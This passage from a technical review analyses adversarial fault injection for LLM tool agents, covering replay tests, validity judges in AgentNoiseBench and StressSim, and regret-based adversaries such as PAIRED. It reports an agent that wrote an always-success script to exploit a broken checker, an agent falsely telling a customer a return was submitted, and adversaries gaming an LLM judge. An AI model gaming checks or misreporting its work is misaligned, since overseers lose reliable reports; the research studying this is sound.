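3. If no sequence passes, reject the fault and pay the adversary nothing.

A recorded solution will run into most of the faults if it looks up the order and uses the reply to issue the refund. If it already contains the order details, it can issue the refund without the lookup. The example solutions for the retail tasks work this way, because they consist only of calls that change the database.

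| Fault | Solution that uses the lookup | Solution that only issues the refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timeout | Breaks, but a retry recovers | Passes |
| 2. Blocked lookup with a substitute | Breaks, but the substitute recovers | Passes |
| 3. Total blockage | Breaks, and nothing recovers | Breaks, and nothing recovers |
| 4. False "no such order" | Breaks, but ignoring the reply recovers | Passes |
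| 5. Coin flip | Passes half the time | Passes half the time |

Replay, like any test that checks only solvability, rejects faults that make the task impossible but accepts a lookup that falsely returns "no such order". Requiring the recorded solution to read the lookup doesn't help, because an adversary that knows the reply is false can supply a second sequence of steps that ignores it.

The coin flip passes or fails by luck. Requiring five successful replays would cut its chance of acceptance to about 3%, but any accepted version would still be impossible in half of the training attempts. It would be better to fix the flip's result in advance, as *Bench2Robust* does, and replay the solution under that result.

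### Could the agent have found the solution?

A working solution proves that the task can be completed, but not that the agent could work out how from what it can observe. It is weakest as evidence that the agent could do so when whoever wrote it knows the fault, as the adversary does.

One possible remedy is to run the recovery solution on a second version of the task, in which the order really does not exist and the checker requires that no refund be issued. The solution would be a program that can respond differently to different tool outputs. When the lookup is blocked, a good program calls the substitute tool and acts correctly in both versions. With the false "no such order", the lookup returns the same output in both. If the refund tool accepts any order number, no program can distinguish the two versions, so none can pass both and the designers would reject the fault. This test is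 also only a proposal, and someone would have to write the second version of each task.

A solver that doesn't know the fault gives better evidence than one that does. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, used such a solver to screen command-line tasks. They started with 14,399 generated environments and had GPT-5.4 remove those with visible defects. An agent running on GPT-5.4 then attempted each remaining task twice, and the researchers dropped the tasks it failed both times, leaving about 3,500.

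This screening loses some good tasks. If the solver succeeds on a task 30% of the time, it will fail both attempts 49% of the time, and the task will be dropped. The result also depends on how careful the solver is. A careful solver that reads "no such order" would stop, and the fault would be rejected, while a reckless one would issue the refund anyway and make the fault look acceptable.

Both kinds of screening start at the beginning of the task, so they test whether the task is solvable but not whether the agent can still recover later. For example, an agent that has already cancelled the wrong order may be unable to follow the recorded solution. If the adversary chooses faults during the episode, the designers would need to save the current state and find a solution from there.

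### When the emulator is inconsistent

Replay assumes that the tools will respond to the agent's calls as they did to those in the recorded solution. A real database usually does, but a language model emulating the tools may not. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, emulate tools. For each of 400 calls, a model received the tool's code and the exact state of the environment. It had to write the tool's reply and list the resulting changes, which the researchers compared with those from running the code.

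The models got the state right at least 99% of the time when a call should have changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it should have changed something. No model exceeded 4% on calls that required five changes. GLM-5 gave exactly the right reply to 90% of these calls but got the state right for only 2%. Letting models reason first helped some of them, but GPT-5.4 stayed at about 23%.

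These figures overstate the problem for a refund task because the scoring requires the whole state to match, including timestamps that can't be predicted without running the code. Such values appear in about a quarter of the failures on calls with three or more changes, and a checker that reads only the refund record would ignore many of them. But the emulator could also report a successful refund without adding it to the database, so the agent would see no error. A correct solution would then either fail the replay, or pass it and fail when the agent makes the same calls in training.

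Some emulators also rejected valid calls for invented reasons. When a tool should have added three wildlife observations, three models rejected valid latitudes, and a fourth rejected the observations as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. If an emulator rejected every refund this way, the task would be impossible even without an adversary. This is another reason to keep the true state in ordinary code, as *Bench2Robust* does. Environments written entirely in code, such as those in *SPADE*, avoid most of this problem.

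In customer-service tasks, a language model often plays the customer too. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent, GPT-5.5, with different simulated customers on τ-bench, an earlier version of the benchmark that *Bench2Robust* uses. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, 82.4% to 84.4% with three leading commercial models playing the customer, and about 48% with two small Qwen models.

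A replay of only the database changes would miss this effect because it leaves out the customer. If the simulated customer refused to give an email address that the agent needed, the agent would score zero whatever it did, even though the recorded solution had passed. A more useful replay would include the conversation and use the same customer simulator as training.

### When the checker is wrong

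Replay is no more reliable than the checker that judges it. Yao and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to reproduce a program that compares software version numbers. The original was broken and reported success for every input, even obviously false comparisons. The checker only tested whether the agent's program agreed with the original. The agent noticed this, wrote a script that always reported success and earned full reward.

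Failure cases could have caught the problem, since a script that always reports success is an obvious one to include. For tool faults, the designers should run the failure cases with the fault active, along with a solution that does nothing. An adversary rewarded when the agent fails would gain nothing from a checker the agent always passes, but the agent would learn a useless shortcut.

The opposite error would benefit the adversary. In another command-line task, the agent had to find the latest video frame at or before a given time. The reference program ran a binary search, which requires a sorted list, on frames that were out of order. For one query it returned 97 instead of 120, so the agent's correct program scored zero. A recorded solution copied from the reference program would pass the replay because it would make the same mistake.

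## AgentNoiseBench and StressSim: maximising difficulty under a validity judge

Replay requires a working solution for every fault, but two projects from 2026, *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and StressSim, do not. They search for whatever makes an agent fail most often while keeping the task valid. *AgentNoiseBench* alters tool outputs and user messages, while StressSim alters only the behaviour of a simulated user. Both projects test agents rather than train them, but a tool emulator rewarded for agent failure would need the same kind of validity condition. Usually, a language model enforces this condition by acting as a validity judge.

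### AgentNoiseBench: noise tuned against o3

In AgentNoiseBench, a language model G receives a tool output or user message x and returns an altered version. Its weights stay fixed, and the researchers change only its prompt, θ. They look for the prompt that will

maximise L(o3, G(x; θ)) subject to solvable(G(x; θ)) = 1.

L measures how much the noise worsens the performance of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a fixed reference agent. After the search, the researchers freeze the prompt and use it for every model, so all agents face the same kind of noise. They expect noise that disrupts a strong agent to disrupt others too.

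The types of noise come from logs of real interactions. Tools may fail, leave out data, return wrong facts, add misleading comments or surround the answer with irrelevant detail. Users may be vague, contradict themselves or change the subject.

The paper counts 24 models, although its main table has 25 rows, some of them for the same model with and without extended reasoning. Nearly every score fell, by an average of 20.8%. These are some of the success rates on τ²-bench:

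| Agent | No noise | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-Max, with reasoning | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Tool noise reduced o3's performance on these tasks less than any other model's, even though the noise was tuned against o3. A single prompt has to work for every task, so it probably produces general-purpose noise rather than noise that targets o3's particular weaknesses.

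### The missing solvability test

Wang and colleagues do not explain how they decide whether a task is still solvable. Their formula contains an indicator that equals 1 if it is, and they promise strict constraints, but neither the main text nor the appendices describe a judge, a replayed solution or a human check.

The appendices do give examples of noisy tool outputs. A customer asks how many suitcases they can bring, and the working tool returns an economy reservation with one bag. The incomplete, misleading and padded replies all keep the correct number of bags. The misleading one adds that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags for free, which a careful agent can disregard. The reply with wrong facts shows a first-class reservation with three bags. An agent that answers "three" has not been careless, unless another tool would have shown the true booking. If the checker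 accepts only "one", this fault is unfair in the same way as the false "no such order" in the refund example.

The remaining example is a "service unavailable" error, which doesn't indicate whether a second call would work. The formula has a related gap, because it applies the solvability condition to one altered input at a time. An error that meets this condition on its own, because the agent can retry, may make the task unsolvable if every call returns it.

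Wang and colleagues also propose a stricter score, which counts a success only if the noise never misled the agent. Under this score, an agent that receives the false "no such order" might have no way to succeed. If it stops, it fails the checker, and if it issues the refund anyway, it has arguably taken an unjustified step.

### What a reference agent's failure shows

o3's failures alone cannot show whether a task was impossible or merely hard. Its score of 0.57 is an average over many tasks and four trials of each. It could have had a 57% chance on every task, or the noise could have made some tasks impossible while o3 did well on the rest. Searching for noise that lowers this score favours impossible tasks, which defeat o3 every time, so everything depends on the unexplained solvability test.

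Comparing several agents can show that tasks are still solvable with noise, if one of the agents succeeds. On in-store service tasks with incomplete tool replies, GPT-4.1 fell from 59% to 13%, but o3 scored 62%, close to its 64% without noise. Most of those tasks must have been solvable, so most of GPT-4.1's drop came from its own weaknesses.

The results for failed tool calls on delivery tasks are harder to interpret. All 16 agents in that comparison had their success rates fall by more than half, and the best, GPT-5.2, scored only 28.7%. The failed calls may have made the tasks harder for every agent, or they may have made many tasks impossible. The size of the losses is also uncertain, because the detailed tables give different noise-free scores. For o3 on delivery tasks, one table gives 53.7% and another gives 39.0%.

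The choice of reference agent can change which tasks appear solvable. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested agents on a real file system, where one of the faults made a file unreadable. Agents normally could not repair the file's permissions. When they were allowed to do so on 24 tasks, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. A designer who used the Llama model as the reference, and took its failures as proof that tasks were impossible, would have discarded many that DeepSeek could solve.

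Changing the agent's method can also show whether a failed task was solvable. *AgentCheck*, a workbench for repeating a run with the identical fault, let developers test fixes on the weakest of five agents. Adding retries raised the agent's success on timeouts from as little as 30% to 100%, so those tasks had been solvable. With stale data, success stayed at 30% or 40% whichever fix they used. The agent may have had no way to find the current value, or the fixes may not have made it look for one.

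### How StressSim defines a valid conversation

*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* describes StressSim, a system that plays a difficult but honest customer and has an explicit validity test. One component tracks the customer's goals, a planner decides what the customer should do next, and a third writes the message. The search changes only the planner's prompt, separately for each task and each agent.

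For a conversation to be valid, the user must state or confirm every piece of information the task requires, without the agent supplying it first. The user's behaviour must also pass five checks:

- it sounds natural
- it is consistent
- it does not obstruct progress
- it is not excessively repetitive
- it aims at the assigned goal

One call to a language model checks the information and another checks the behaviour. A single failed check makes the whole conversation invalid.

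The adversary's score for a conversation is

R = −(share of sub-tasks completed) − 5 × (1 − C),

where C is 1 if the conversation is valid and 0 otherwise. The best possible score is 0, for a valid conversation in which the agent completes nothing. A valid conversation never scores below −1, and an invalid one never scores above −5.

The search has a budget of 20 conversations per task. It tries each prompt once, selects the highest-scoring valid ones, and has a language model write variations after reading what happened. With only one trial, a prompt can score highly by chance. On MultiWOZ, a benchmark of travel and restaurant bookings, the Kimi K2.6 agent succeeds in 92% of conversations with a standard user. Even if all 20 prompts had no effect, the agent would have about a 79% chance of failing at least once, and the search would favour the prompt it failed on. Chance affects the final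 results less, because the researchers evaluated the chosen prompts on five valid conversations per task.

### Success and validity side by side

The main experiment covers three agents and 50 tasks from each of three sets. The first figure in each table cell estimates how often an agent would succeed in four out of four conversations about the same task. The second is the share of first attempts that the judge accepted as valid.

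| Tasks | Agent | Standard user | StressSim | "Unavailable service" user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | GPT-5.4 nano | 53% / 92% | 17% / 96% | 4% / 80% |
| MultiWOZ | Kimi K2.6 | 82% / 94% | 38% / 94% | 21% / 84% |
| MultiWOZ | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92% / 92% | 62% / 100% | 16% / 98% |
| Retail | GPT-5.4 nano | 8% / 86% | 0% / 90% | 4% / 64% |
| Retail | Kimi K2.6 | 32% / 90% | 0% / 92% | 20% / 96% |
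| Retail | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32% / 96% | 10% / 100% | 20% / 80% |
| Airline | GPT-5.4 nano | 0% / 98% | 0% / 94% | 3% / 94% |
| Airline | Kimi K2.6 | 20% / 92% | 7% / 94% | 15% / 78% |
| Airline | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% / 100% | 8% / 92% | 16% / 88% |

StressSim mostly made agents less consistent rather than unable to solve the tasks. For Gemini on retail tasks, the chance of succeeding in all four attempts fell from 32% to 10%, but the chance of succeeding at least once fell only from 79% to 67%. At least two-thirds of the tasks therefore remained solvable in some conversation with the difficult user. This does not prove that every conversation was solvable, because the simulated user behaves differently each time.

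The abstract also names GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger OpenAI model that is missing from the main results but appears in a separate test of whether attacks transfer between agents on retail tasks. Prompts tuned against Sol cut the rate at which it succeeded four times out of four from 29.6% to 11.2%, and the judge accepted every first attempt. Prompts tuned against GPT-5.4 nano or Gemini left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.4% and 30.4%. A frozen noise prompt like the one in AgentNoiseBench may therefore miss the weaknesses of later agents.

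Some of the failures StressSim found are clearly the agent's fault. In one retail conversation, Kimi told the customer it had submitted a return but had never called the return tool. The same conversation also raises doubts about the judge. After Kimi explained that the return label would arrive by email, the customer asked about it in four more messages in a row, which seems to violate the rule against excessive repetition.

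### The customer who asks for an unavailable service

The last column of the table comes from one of four hand-written difficult users. This one, introduced in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), asks for services the agent cannot provide. On MultiWOZ it lowered success further than StressSim did for all three agents. The StressSim paper notes that it also lowered validity, to 80% for GPT-5.4 nano and 84% for Kimi. For Gemini, however, the judge accepted 98% of first attempts, and the rate of succeeding four times out of four was only 16%, compared with 62% under StressSim.

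Rejected conversations cannot explain the lower success rates, because the researchers discarded them and tried again. StressSim's short search may have missed a strong and legitimate strategy, or the judge may accept some conversations that are not a fair test. A customer can ask for something unavailable and still sound natural, consistent and eager to complete the original booking. The test's fairness depends on what the agent's tools can do and how the checker treats the extra request, but the validity criteria cover neither. Such requests are not always so damaging, since StressSim did more harm on the retail and airline tasks.

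One of the judge's behaviour checks is meant to determine whether the user is pursuing the assigned goal, but the published prompt for that check includes only the conversation, not the goal.

The information check has a gap too, because it tests whether the user gives each detail but not when. In 48% of the MultiWOZ prompts and 34% of the τ-bench prompts, StressSim had the user hold back a detail until later. Another 8% of the τ-bench prompts ordered the requests so that an early action could block a later one. Suppose a shop allows one change per order. A customer asks for a different colour and, after the agent has made that change, asks for a different address. The check passes because the customer has given all the information. The agent could have solved the task by asking about other changes first, but it cannot recover after changing the colour.

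### How often is the judge wrong?

Two people labelled 100 conversations using the same criteria as the judge. On whether a conversation was valid overall, Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.68 between the judge and one person, 0.84 between the judge and the other, and 0.84 between the two people. The judge agreed with them least on the information check, where kappa was 0.34 and 0.74, mainly because the judge was too strict.

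A strict judge rejects some valid conversations, but an adversary benefits only when the judge accepts an invalid one. The published rates imply that the judge accepted 51 of the 100 conversations, and that one person considered five of those invalid while the other considered three invalid. This is encouraging, but both people applied the judge's criteria, so their ratings cannot reveal what the criteria leave out. The paper also gives no separate figures for conversations from optimised users, where the judge is more likely to accept invalid conversations.

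### When cheating pays

Suppose an adversary can choose between a valid perturbation that leaves the agent with 0.4 success and an invalid one that always defeats it. The valid one scores −0.4 on average. The invalid one scores 0 if the judge accepts it and −5 if not. If the judge accepts it with probability q, its average score is −5(1 − q), so cheating pays when

5(1 − q) < 0.4, which means q > 0.92.

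More generally, an invalid perturbation scores better than the best valid one when q exceeds 1 − s/β, where s is the agent's success under the best valid perturbation and β is the penalty.

| Penalty | Cheating pays above this q if s = 0.4 | Cheating pays above this q if s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Cheating becomes more attractive as the agent improves, because valid perturbations then earn the adversary less.

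In the human check, StressSim's judge accepted 12% of the conversations that one person called invalid and 6% of those that the other person called invalid. Both figures are far below 0.92, but they are averages, and an adversary needs only one kind of invalid perturbation that the judge almost always accepts.

An optimiser can find such a blind spot just by keeping whatever scores highest. If a judge catches 99% of invalid perturbations and a search tries 1,000 perturbations, half of them invalid, about five invalid ones get through. If those five always defeat the agent and every valid one leaves it some chance of success, the five highest-scoring perturbations are all invalid. The effect would grow in reinforcement learning, because each reward for an invalid perturbation makes the emulator more likely to use it again.

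StressSim anticipates some of this. Its prompt tells the judge to penalise users who reveal the required details while avoiding realistic progress, which it calls "reward-hacking behaviour". Doubling the search budget to 40 conversations for Gemini on retail tasks left validity at 100%. But the same judge guides the search and measures validity, so that figure would not reveal the judge's blind spots. A better audit would use a judge that played no part in the search, or people who read the highest-scoring perturbations instead of a random sample. A tool emulator in training would need such an audit more than StressSim does, since it would make many thousands of attempts rather than 20.

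### Penalties and outright rejection

Designers could reject invalid perturbations outright instead of subtracting a penalty. Whether this is stricter depends on how they score rejected attempts. If they leave those attempts out of the average, the adversary isn't penalised for them. An invalid perturbation that always defeats the agent then gets a perfect average of 0, even if the judge accepts it only once in ten attempts. StressSim's final evaluation discards invalid conversations in this way, so its success rates mean little without the validity rates.

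Suppose a rejected attempt scores −1, the same as a complete success by the agent on StressSim's scale. Cheating in the first example then becomes worthwhile once q exceeds 0.6. A penalty of 5 deters cheating much more strongly.

The strictest rule would test each perturbation many times and drop it permanently after one rejection. A perturbation that the judge accepts with probability q = 0.92 would survive 20 independent checks only 19% of the time, but one that the judge always accepts would still survive. The rule would also drop some valid perturbations. A valid one that the judge wrongly rejects 2% of the time would fail at least one of the 20 checks in about a third of cases.

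StressSim's search works more like outright rejection than its penalty formula suggests. Because it tries each prompt only once, a prompt whose conversation is rejected always ranks below one whose conversation is accepted, whether the penalty is 2, 5 or 10. StressSim reports that lowering the penalty from 10 to 2 strengthened the attack on Kimi, cutting Kimi's rate of succeeding four times out of four from 42% to 34%, and reduced validity from 98% to 90%. But the published selection rule ranks prompts the same way at both settings, so much of the difference may be chance.

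Testing each prompt once also removes the protection of the 0.92 threshold. A prompt that usually produces invalid conversations can be selected if the judge accepts its only trial, but its validity rate would then drop in the final evaluation. StressSim's validity rate stayed at 90% or above, so if its chosen prompts are invalid, the judge rarely detects it.

### Giving the judge something to check against

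*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* provides evidence that language models judge more consistently when they have a correct answer to compare against. Two models sorted 216 runs into types of behaviour, such as retry loops and fabricated answers, and chose the same type in 67% of runs (kappa 0.58). When they instead compared each final answer with the known correct result, they agreed on 94% (kappa 0.91). These figures concern what agents did, not whether their tasks were solvable, but they suggest that designers should ask a judge specific questions, such as whether any working tool still returns the order's status, rather than whether a fault is "reasonable".

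In an early version of the same project's monitoring system, a language model vetoed answers it considered fabricated but had no way to verify its verdicts. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 blocked wrong answers and 39 blocked correct ones. The researchers then moved most of the checking into code, which tests, for instance, whether the values in an answer appear in any tool output. With the new monitor, fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs with faults.

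The monitor helped much less when a tool returned only part of the data, cutting fabrication from 38.3% to 32.1%. It activates only after an error appears, and a truncated reply contains no error. *AgentPerturb* (2026), which compares runs with and without altered inputs, found that agents often pass on unverified information without recognising the alteration. A validity judge that sees only what the agent sees would probably miss the same faults.

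### What the judge needs to see

The refund example contains three faults that a validity judge should reject or at least flag. The table shows how much the judge could detect as it gets more information.

| Fault | Only the altered reply | Also the clean reply, task and checker | Also the fault history and the rule for later faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Total blockage | Looks like a temporary failure | The lookup matters, but other routes may work | No route is left |
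| 4. False "no such order" | Looks normal | The reply is false and the checker demands the refund | Shows whether another reply exposes the error |
| 5. Coin flip | Looks like a working or failed tool | Still no sign of the coin flip | The task is impossible on tails |

To recognise total blockage, the judge needs a list of the tools that could complete the refund and a record of which ones are blocked and for how long. Otherwise the adversary could block them one at a time, and each new fault would look temporary. Code can keep this record more reliably than a language model. Scenario control avoids the problem by fixing in advance which tools stay blocked.

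A single run doesn't reveal that a coin flip decides whether the refund tool fails. If the flip lands on heads, the tool works and the run looks normal. The judge would need access to the rule that produces the fault, unless the designers fix the result of the flip in advance.

A judge is most useful for the false "no such order" reply, because the task remains solvable and the fault passes replay. The judge needs to see the clean reply, which does not exist if one emulator generates the false reply directly. The designers could have a separate model write and store the clean reply first, and let the adversary alter only a copy. The judge also needs to see everything the agent has read, because an order confirmation earlier in the conversation could make the fault fair.

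A judge shown that the order exists might require too much of the agent. To avoid this, designers could use a method that neither project tested. They would first show the judge only what the agent has read and ask what a careful agent should do. They would then compare its answer with what the checker rewards, and reject the fault if the judge answers that the agent should stop but the checker requires a refund.

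## PAIRED: paying the adversary for regret

An adversary rewarded for the agent's failures gains whenever an impossible fault gets past the validity judge. Designers can remove that incentive by rewarding the adversary for regret instead, as Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Regret is the best return achievable in an environment minus the return the agent gets there. If no policy can complete a task, the best return is no higher than the agent's, so the adversary gets no reward.

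They named their algorithm PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) and tested it on mazes and a simulated robot. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey of training methods for reasoning models, still starts its account of automatic environment design with PAIRED.

### Three ways to complete an unfinished environment

Dennis and colleagues start with a partly unspecified environment. In a maze, the rules of movement and the reward stay fixed, while the positions of the walls, the goal and the agent are free parameters. A choice of values for these parameters, written θ, produces a complete maze. For the refund agent, θ would be the fault, while the shop, the customer's request and the checker would stay fixed. Unsupervised environment design means choosing θ automatically to help the current agent keep learning.

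The developers do not know which environments the agent will meet after training, or how often. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) analysed several rules for making decisions under this kind of uncertainty. Dennis and colleagues match three such rules to three ways of choosing the environment θ. In the table, U(π, θ) is the average return of policy π in θ.

| How to choose θ | What the agent's policy π should achieve | Reasoning |
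|---|---|---|
| Random filling | The highest average of U(π, θ) over all θ | With no reason to expect one environment more than another, treat them as equally likely (Laplace) |
| Minimax adversary | The highest value of min over θ of U(π, θ) | To play safe, treat nature as an opponent (Wald) |
| Minimax regret | The lowest value of max over θ of [max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ)] | Never fall far short of what was possible (Savage) |

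Random filling rarely produces anything as structured as a maze with long corridors, and it doesn't adapt to the agent. The minimax adversary does adapt, but it chooses θ to minimise the agent's return, which is the −R objective from the refund example. It can block the agent completely, which gives every policy a return of zero. Every policy then has the same worst case, so Wald's rule ranks a skilled agent no higher than one that does nothing.

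If trying has a small cost, the rule even favours doing nothing. Dennis and colleagues illustrate this with two policies and two environments, only one of which anyone can solve:

| | Solvable environment | Impossible environment | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Policy B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Wald's rule picks A because of a one-point difference in an environment where success was never possible. Minimax regret picks B.

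In their second example, one policy scores 75 in each of five environments, which counts as success. Five others each score 100 in four environments and 0 in the remaining one. Random filling selects for average score, so it favors the risky policies, which average 80 even though each fails in one environment. Minimax regret picks the safe policy, because its worst regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of the others.

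In general, minimax regret selects a single policy that succeeds in every environment where success is possible, provided two conditions hold. First, the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of returns within either group. Second, such a policy must exist. A checker that returns only 1 or 0 meets the first condition automatically. The second is harder to meet with tool faults, because two situations that need opposite actions can look the same to the agent.

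### How the algorithm works

The formula for regret requires the best achievable return, which developers rarely know. PAIRED replaces it with the return of a second agent, the antagonist. The agent that the developers actually want to train is the protagonist. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary builds an environment.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
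3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, the protagonist receives its negative, and all three learn from the result.

The protagonist's reward is its own return minus the antagonist's. The protagonist cannot affect the antagonist's return, so it can only gain by doing better itself. With GRPO, subtracting the same antagonist score from every attempt in a group would not change the advantages. Dennis and colleagues also tried training both agents on their ordinary returns and using regret only for the adversary. The agents learned to solve more complex mazes this way, perhaps because regret is a noisy signal.

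In an impossible environment, both agents fail and the difference is zero. The adversary gets a reward only if the antagonist succeeds, which shows that the task is solvable. The antagonist's success therefore serves the same purpose as the recorded solution in a replay test, but nobody has to write the solution in advance. If both agents fail a solvable task, the adversary also gets zero, so the method depends on a capable antagonist.

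Dennis and colleagues argue that regret also leads the adversary to the easiest tasks that the protagonist still fails, because agents score higher when they finish faster. In the mazes, an agent that reaches the goal after M steps, with a limit of T, scores 1 − 0.9 × M/T. Suppose the limit is 250 steps and the protagonist fails two mazes. If the antagonist solves one in 25 steps and the other in 150, the adversary gets 0.91 for the short maze and 0.46 for the long one. Once the protagonist can solve short mazes, the adversary no longer gets a reward for them and has to build longer ones.

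The refund checker has no such bonus. The adversary gets a reward of 1 for any fault that always defeats the protagonist and never the antagonist, however complicated the recovery is. Designers could subtract a little for each tool call, but that would also discourage the extra lookups that can expose a false reply.

The comparison is only meaningful if both agents face the same environment. A maze is complete before either agent enters it, so both can face the same one. A tool emulator that wrote its replies one at a time could help the antagonist and obstruct the protagonist, earning the adversary a high reward without revealing any weakness in the protagonist. To prevent this, the adversary could commit to a rule before either agent starts, such as "the order lookup fails for the whole episode".

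### What the equilibrium result assumes

At a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy if the three players are at a Nash equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist could not do better even by changing their strategies together. In the proof, they treat the adversary and antagonist as a single player, which leaves a two-player zero-sum game to which the classical minimax theorem applies.

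Without the second condition, the guarantee is only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, since it could always copy the antagonist's policy. This is of little use if the antagonist performs poorly. For example, if neither refund agent has discovered the substitute for a blocked lookup, both score zero and the guarantee still holds.

Two variants of PAIRED replaced the fixed antagonist with whichever agent in a group scored highest. In the hardest mazes, they did better than random filling or the minimax adversary but worse than the original. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the loss of coordination between adversary and antagonist explains the drop from the original.

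The proof does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to related methods and states the same limit. Its guarantees hold at equilibrium, but the players are not guaranteed to reach one.

### Mazes and a hopping robot

In the main experiment, the adversary placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 walls on a 13-by-13 grid. The agents saw only a 5-by-5 window around them. For comparison, Dennis and colleagues trained agents on randomly filled grids and on grids from a minimax adversary, which had the same design as PAIRED's but was trained without an antagonist.

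The minimax adversary built mazes with unreachable goals. Agents trained against it never learned to solve longer mazes than agents trained on random grids did. PAIRED's mazes began with few walls and short paths and became more complex as the agents improved.

The researchers then tested the agents on human-designed mazes that the agents had never seen. The first two columns of results below come from this test, and each percentage covers 50 attempts, ten by each of five trained agents. The last column comes from a later experiment by Jiang and colleagues, with eight test mazes and ten training runs per method.

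| Training method | Labyrinth, 2020 | Maze, 2020 | Average return on eight mazes, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random filling | 0% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% | 0.0 |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% | 0.2 |
| Random filling, training only on high-regret mazes | not tested | not tested | 0.6 |

PAIRED beat the minimax adversary both times, but its advantage over random filling disappeared in 2021. Jiang and colleagues point out that the random grids in 2020 had at most 25 walls, while PAIRED's adversary could place 50. When both methods had 50, random filling did better. The 2021 column uses 25 walls for every method and a much shorter training run than the original. The shorter run may have put PAIRED at a disadvantage because its adversary learns slowly.

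The last row suggests that the objective was sound and that training an adversary to pursue it was the weak part. The method in that row generates random mazes, estimates the agent's regret on each from its own returns and predictions, and trains only on the mazes with high estimates. A similar method could work for tool faults. Designers could draw faults at random and keep those with high regret, without training an emulator. Random draws would have to produce useful faults often enough, and Jiang and colleagues warn that random search may fail in more complex settings.

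An early version of PAIRED's adversary moved across the grid tile by tile and decided what to place on each, whereas the final version chose where to put each object. With the early version, the agents learned to solve paths of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 with the final one. Dennis and colleagues think the untrained adversary produced mostly impossible mazes, so both agents failed, regret stayed at zero, and the adversary had nothing to learn from. A tool emulator that begins by breaking most calls could get stuck in the same way, so it would be safer to start with tools that mostly work.

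The second experiment used a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The adversary applied extra forces to its joints, and the researchers gradually raised the limit on these forces from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength over 300 rounds of training. Once the minimax adversary had full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's adversary made the task harder but left it solvable. The policy trained with PAIRED was also more robust when the researchers changed the robot's mass and friction.

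### Regret for the five refund faults

The same invented success rates as before give these values:

| Fault | Agent | Best policy | Reward for failure | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timeout | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2. Blocked lookup with a substitute | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3. Total blockage | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4. False "no such order" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 5. Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

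Total blockage, which had given the adversary the highest reward, now gives it none. The coin flip also gives none, because the agent already succeeds on heads and no policy can succeed on tails. PAIRED's regret estimate for the coin flip could still be positive, since it compares the antagonist's luckiest attempt with the protagonist's average. The blocked lookup now ties for the highest reward.

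It ties with the false "no such order" result. A policy that ignores the lookup and issues the refund anyway passes the checker 80% of the time, and the regret formula treats this as evidence of what a better agent could do. The formula does not account for whether the agent had any reason to ignore the lookup.

The tie would break as the agent learned to use the substitute. Regret for the blocked lookup would fall, and the false reply would then bring the adversary the most reward until the agent learned to disregard it. The table below compares two habits, assuming that an agent that never uses the lookup succeeds 80% of the time whenever the refund tool works.

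| Habit | Timeout | Blocked lookup | Total blockage | False "no such order" | Coin flip | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retries, uses the substitute, believes "no such order" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Issues the refund without looking | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Under minimax regret, the ideal agent is the reckless one. It would retry, use the substitute and issue the refund even when told that the order does not exist, which brings regret to zero on all five faults. The guarantee of success wherever success is possible is a drawback here, because meeting it requires the habit the designers want to avoid.

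Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a case in which regret helps an agent learn the right goal. A mouse in a maze looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner, and it may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. An adversary rewarded for regret can move the cheese until the mouse learns to follow it. This works because the mouse is rewarded for reaching the cheese. The researchers explicitly assume that the reward for the true goal is reliable in such rare cases, but add that real reward functions may be wrong in them. In the refund task, the checker is wrong about the false "no such order", and regret pushes the agent towards the checker's mistake.

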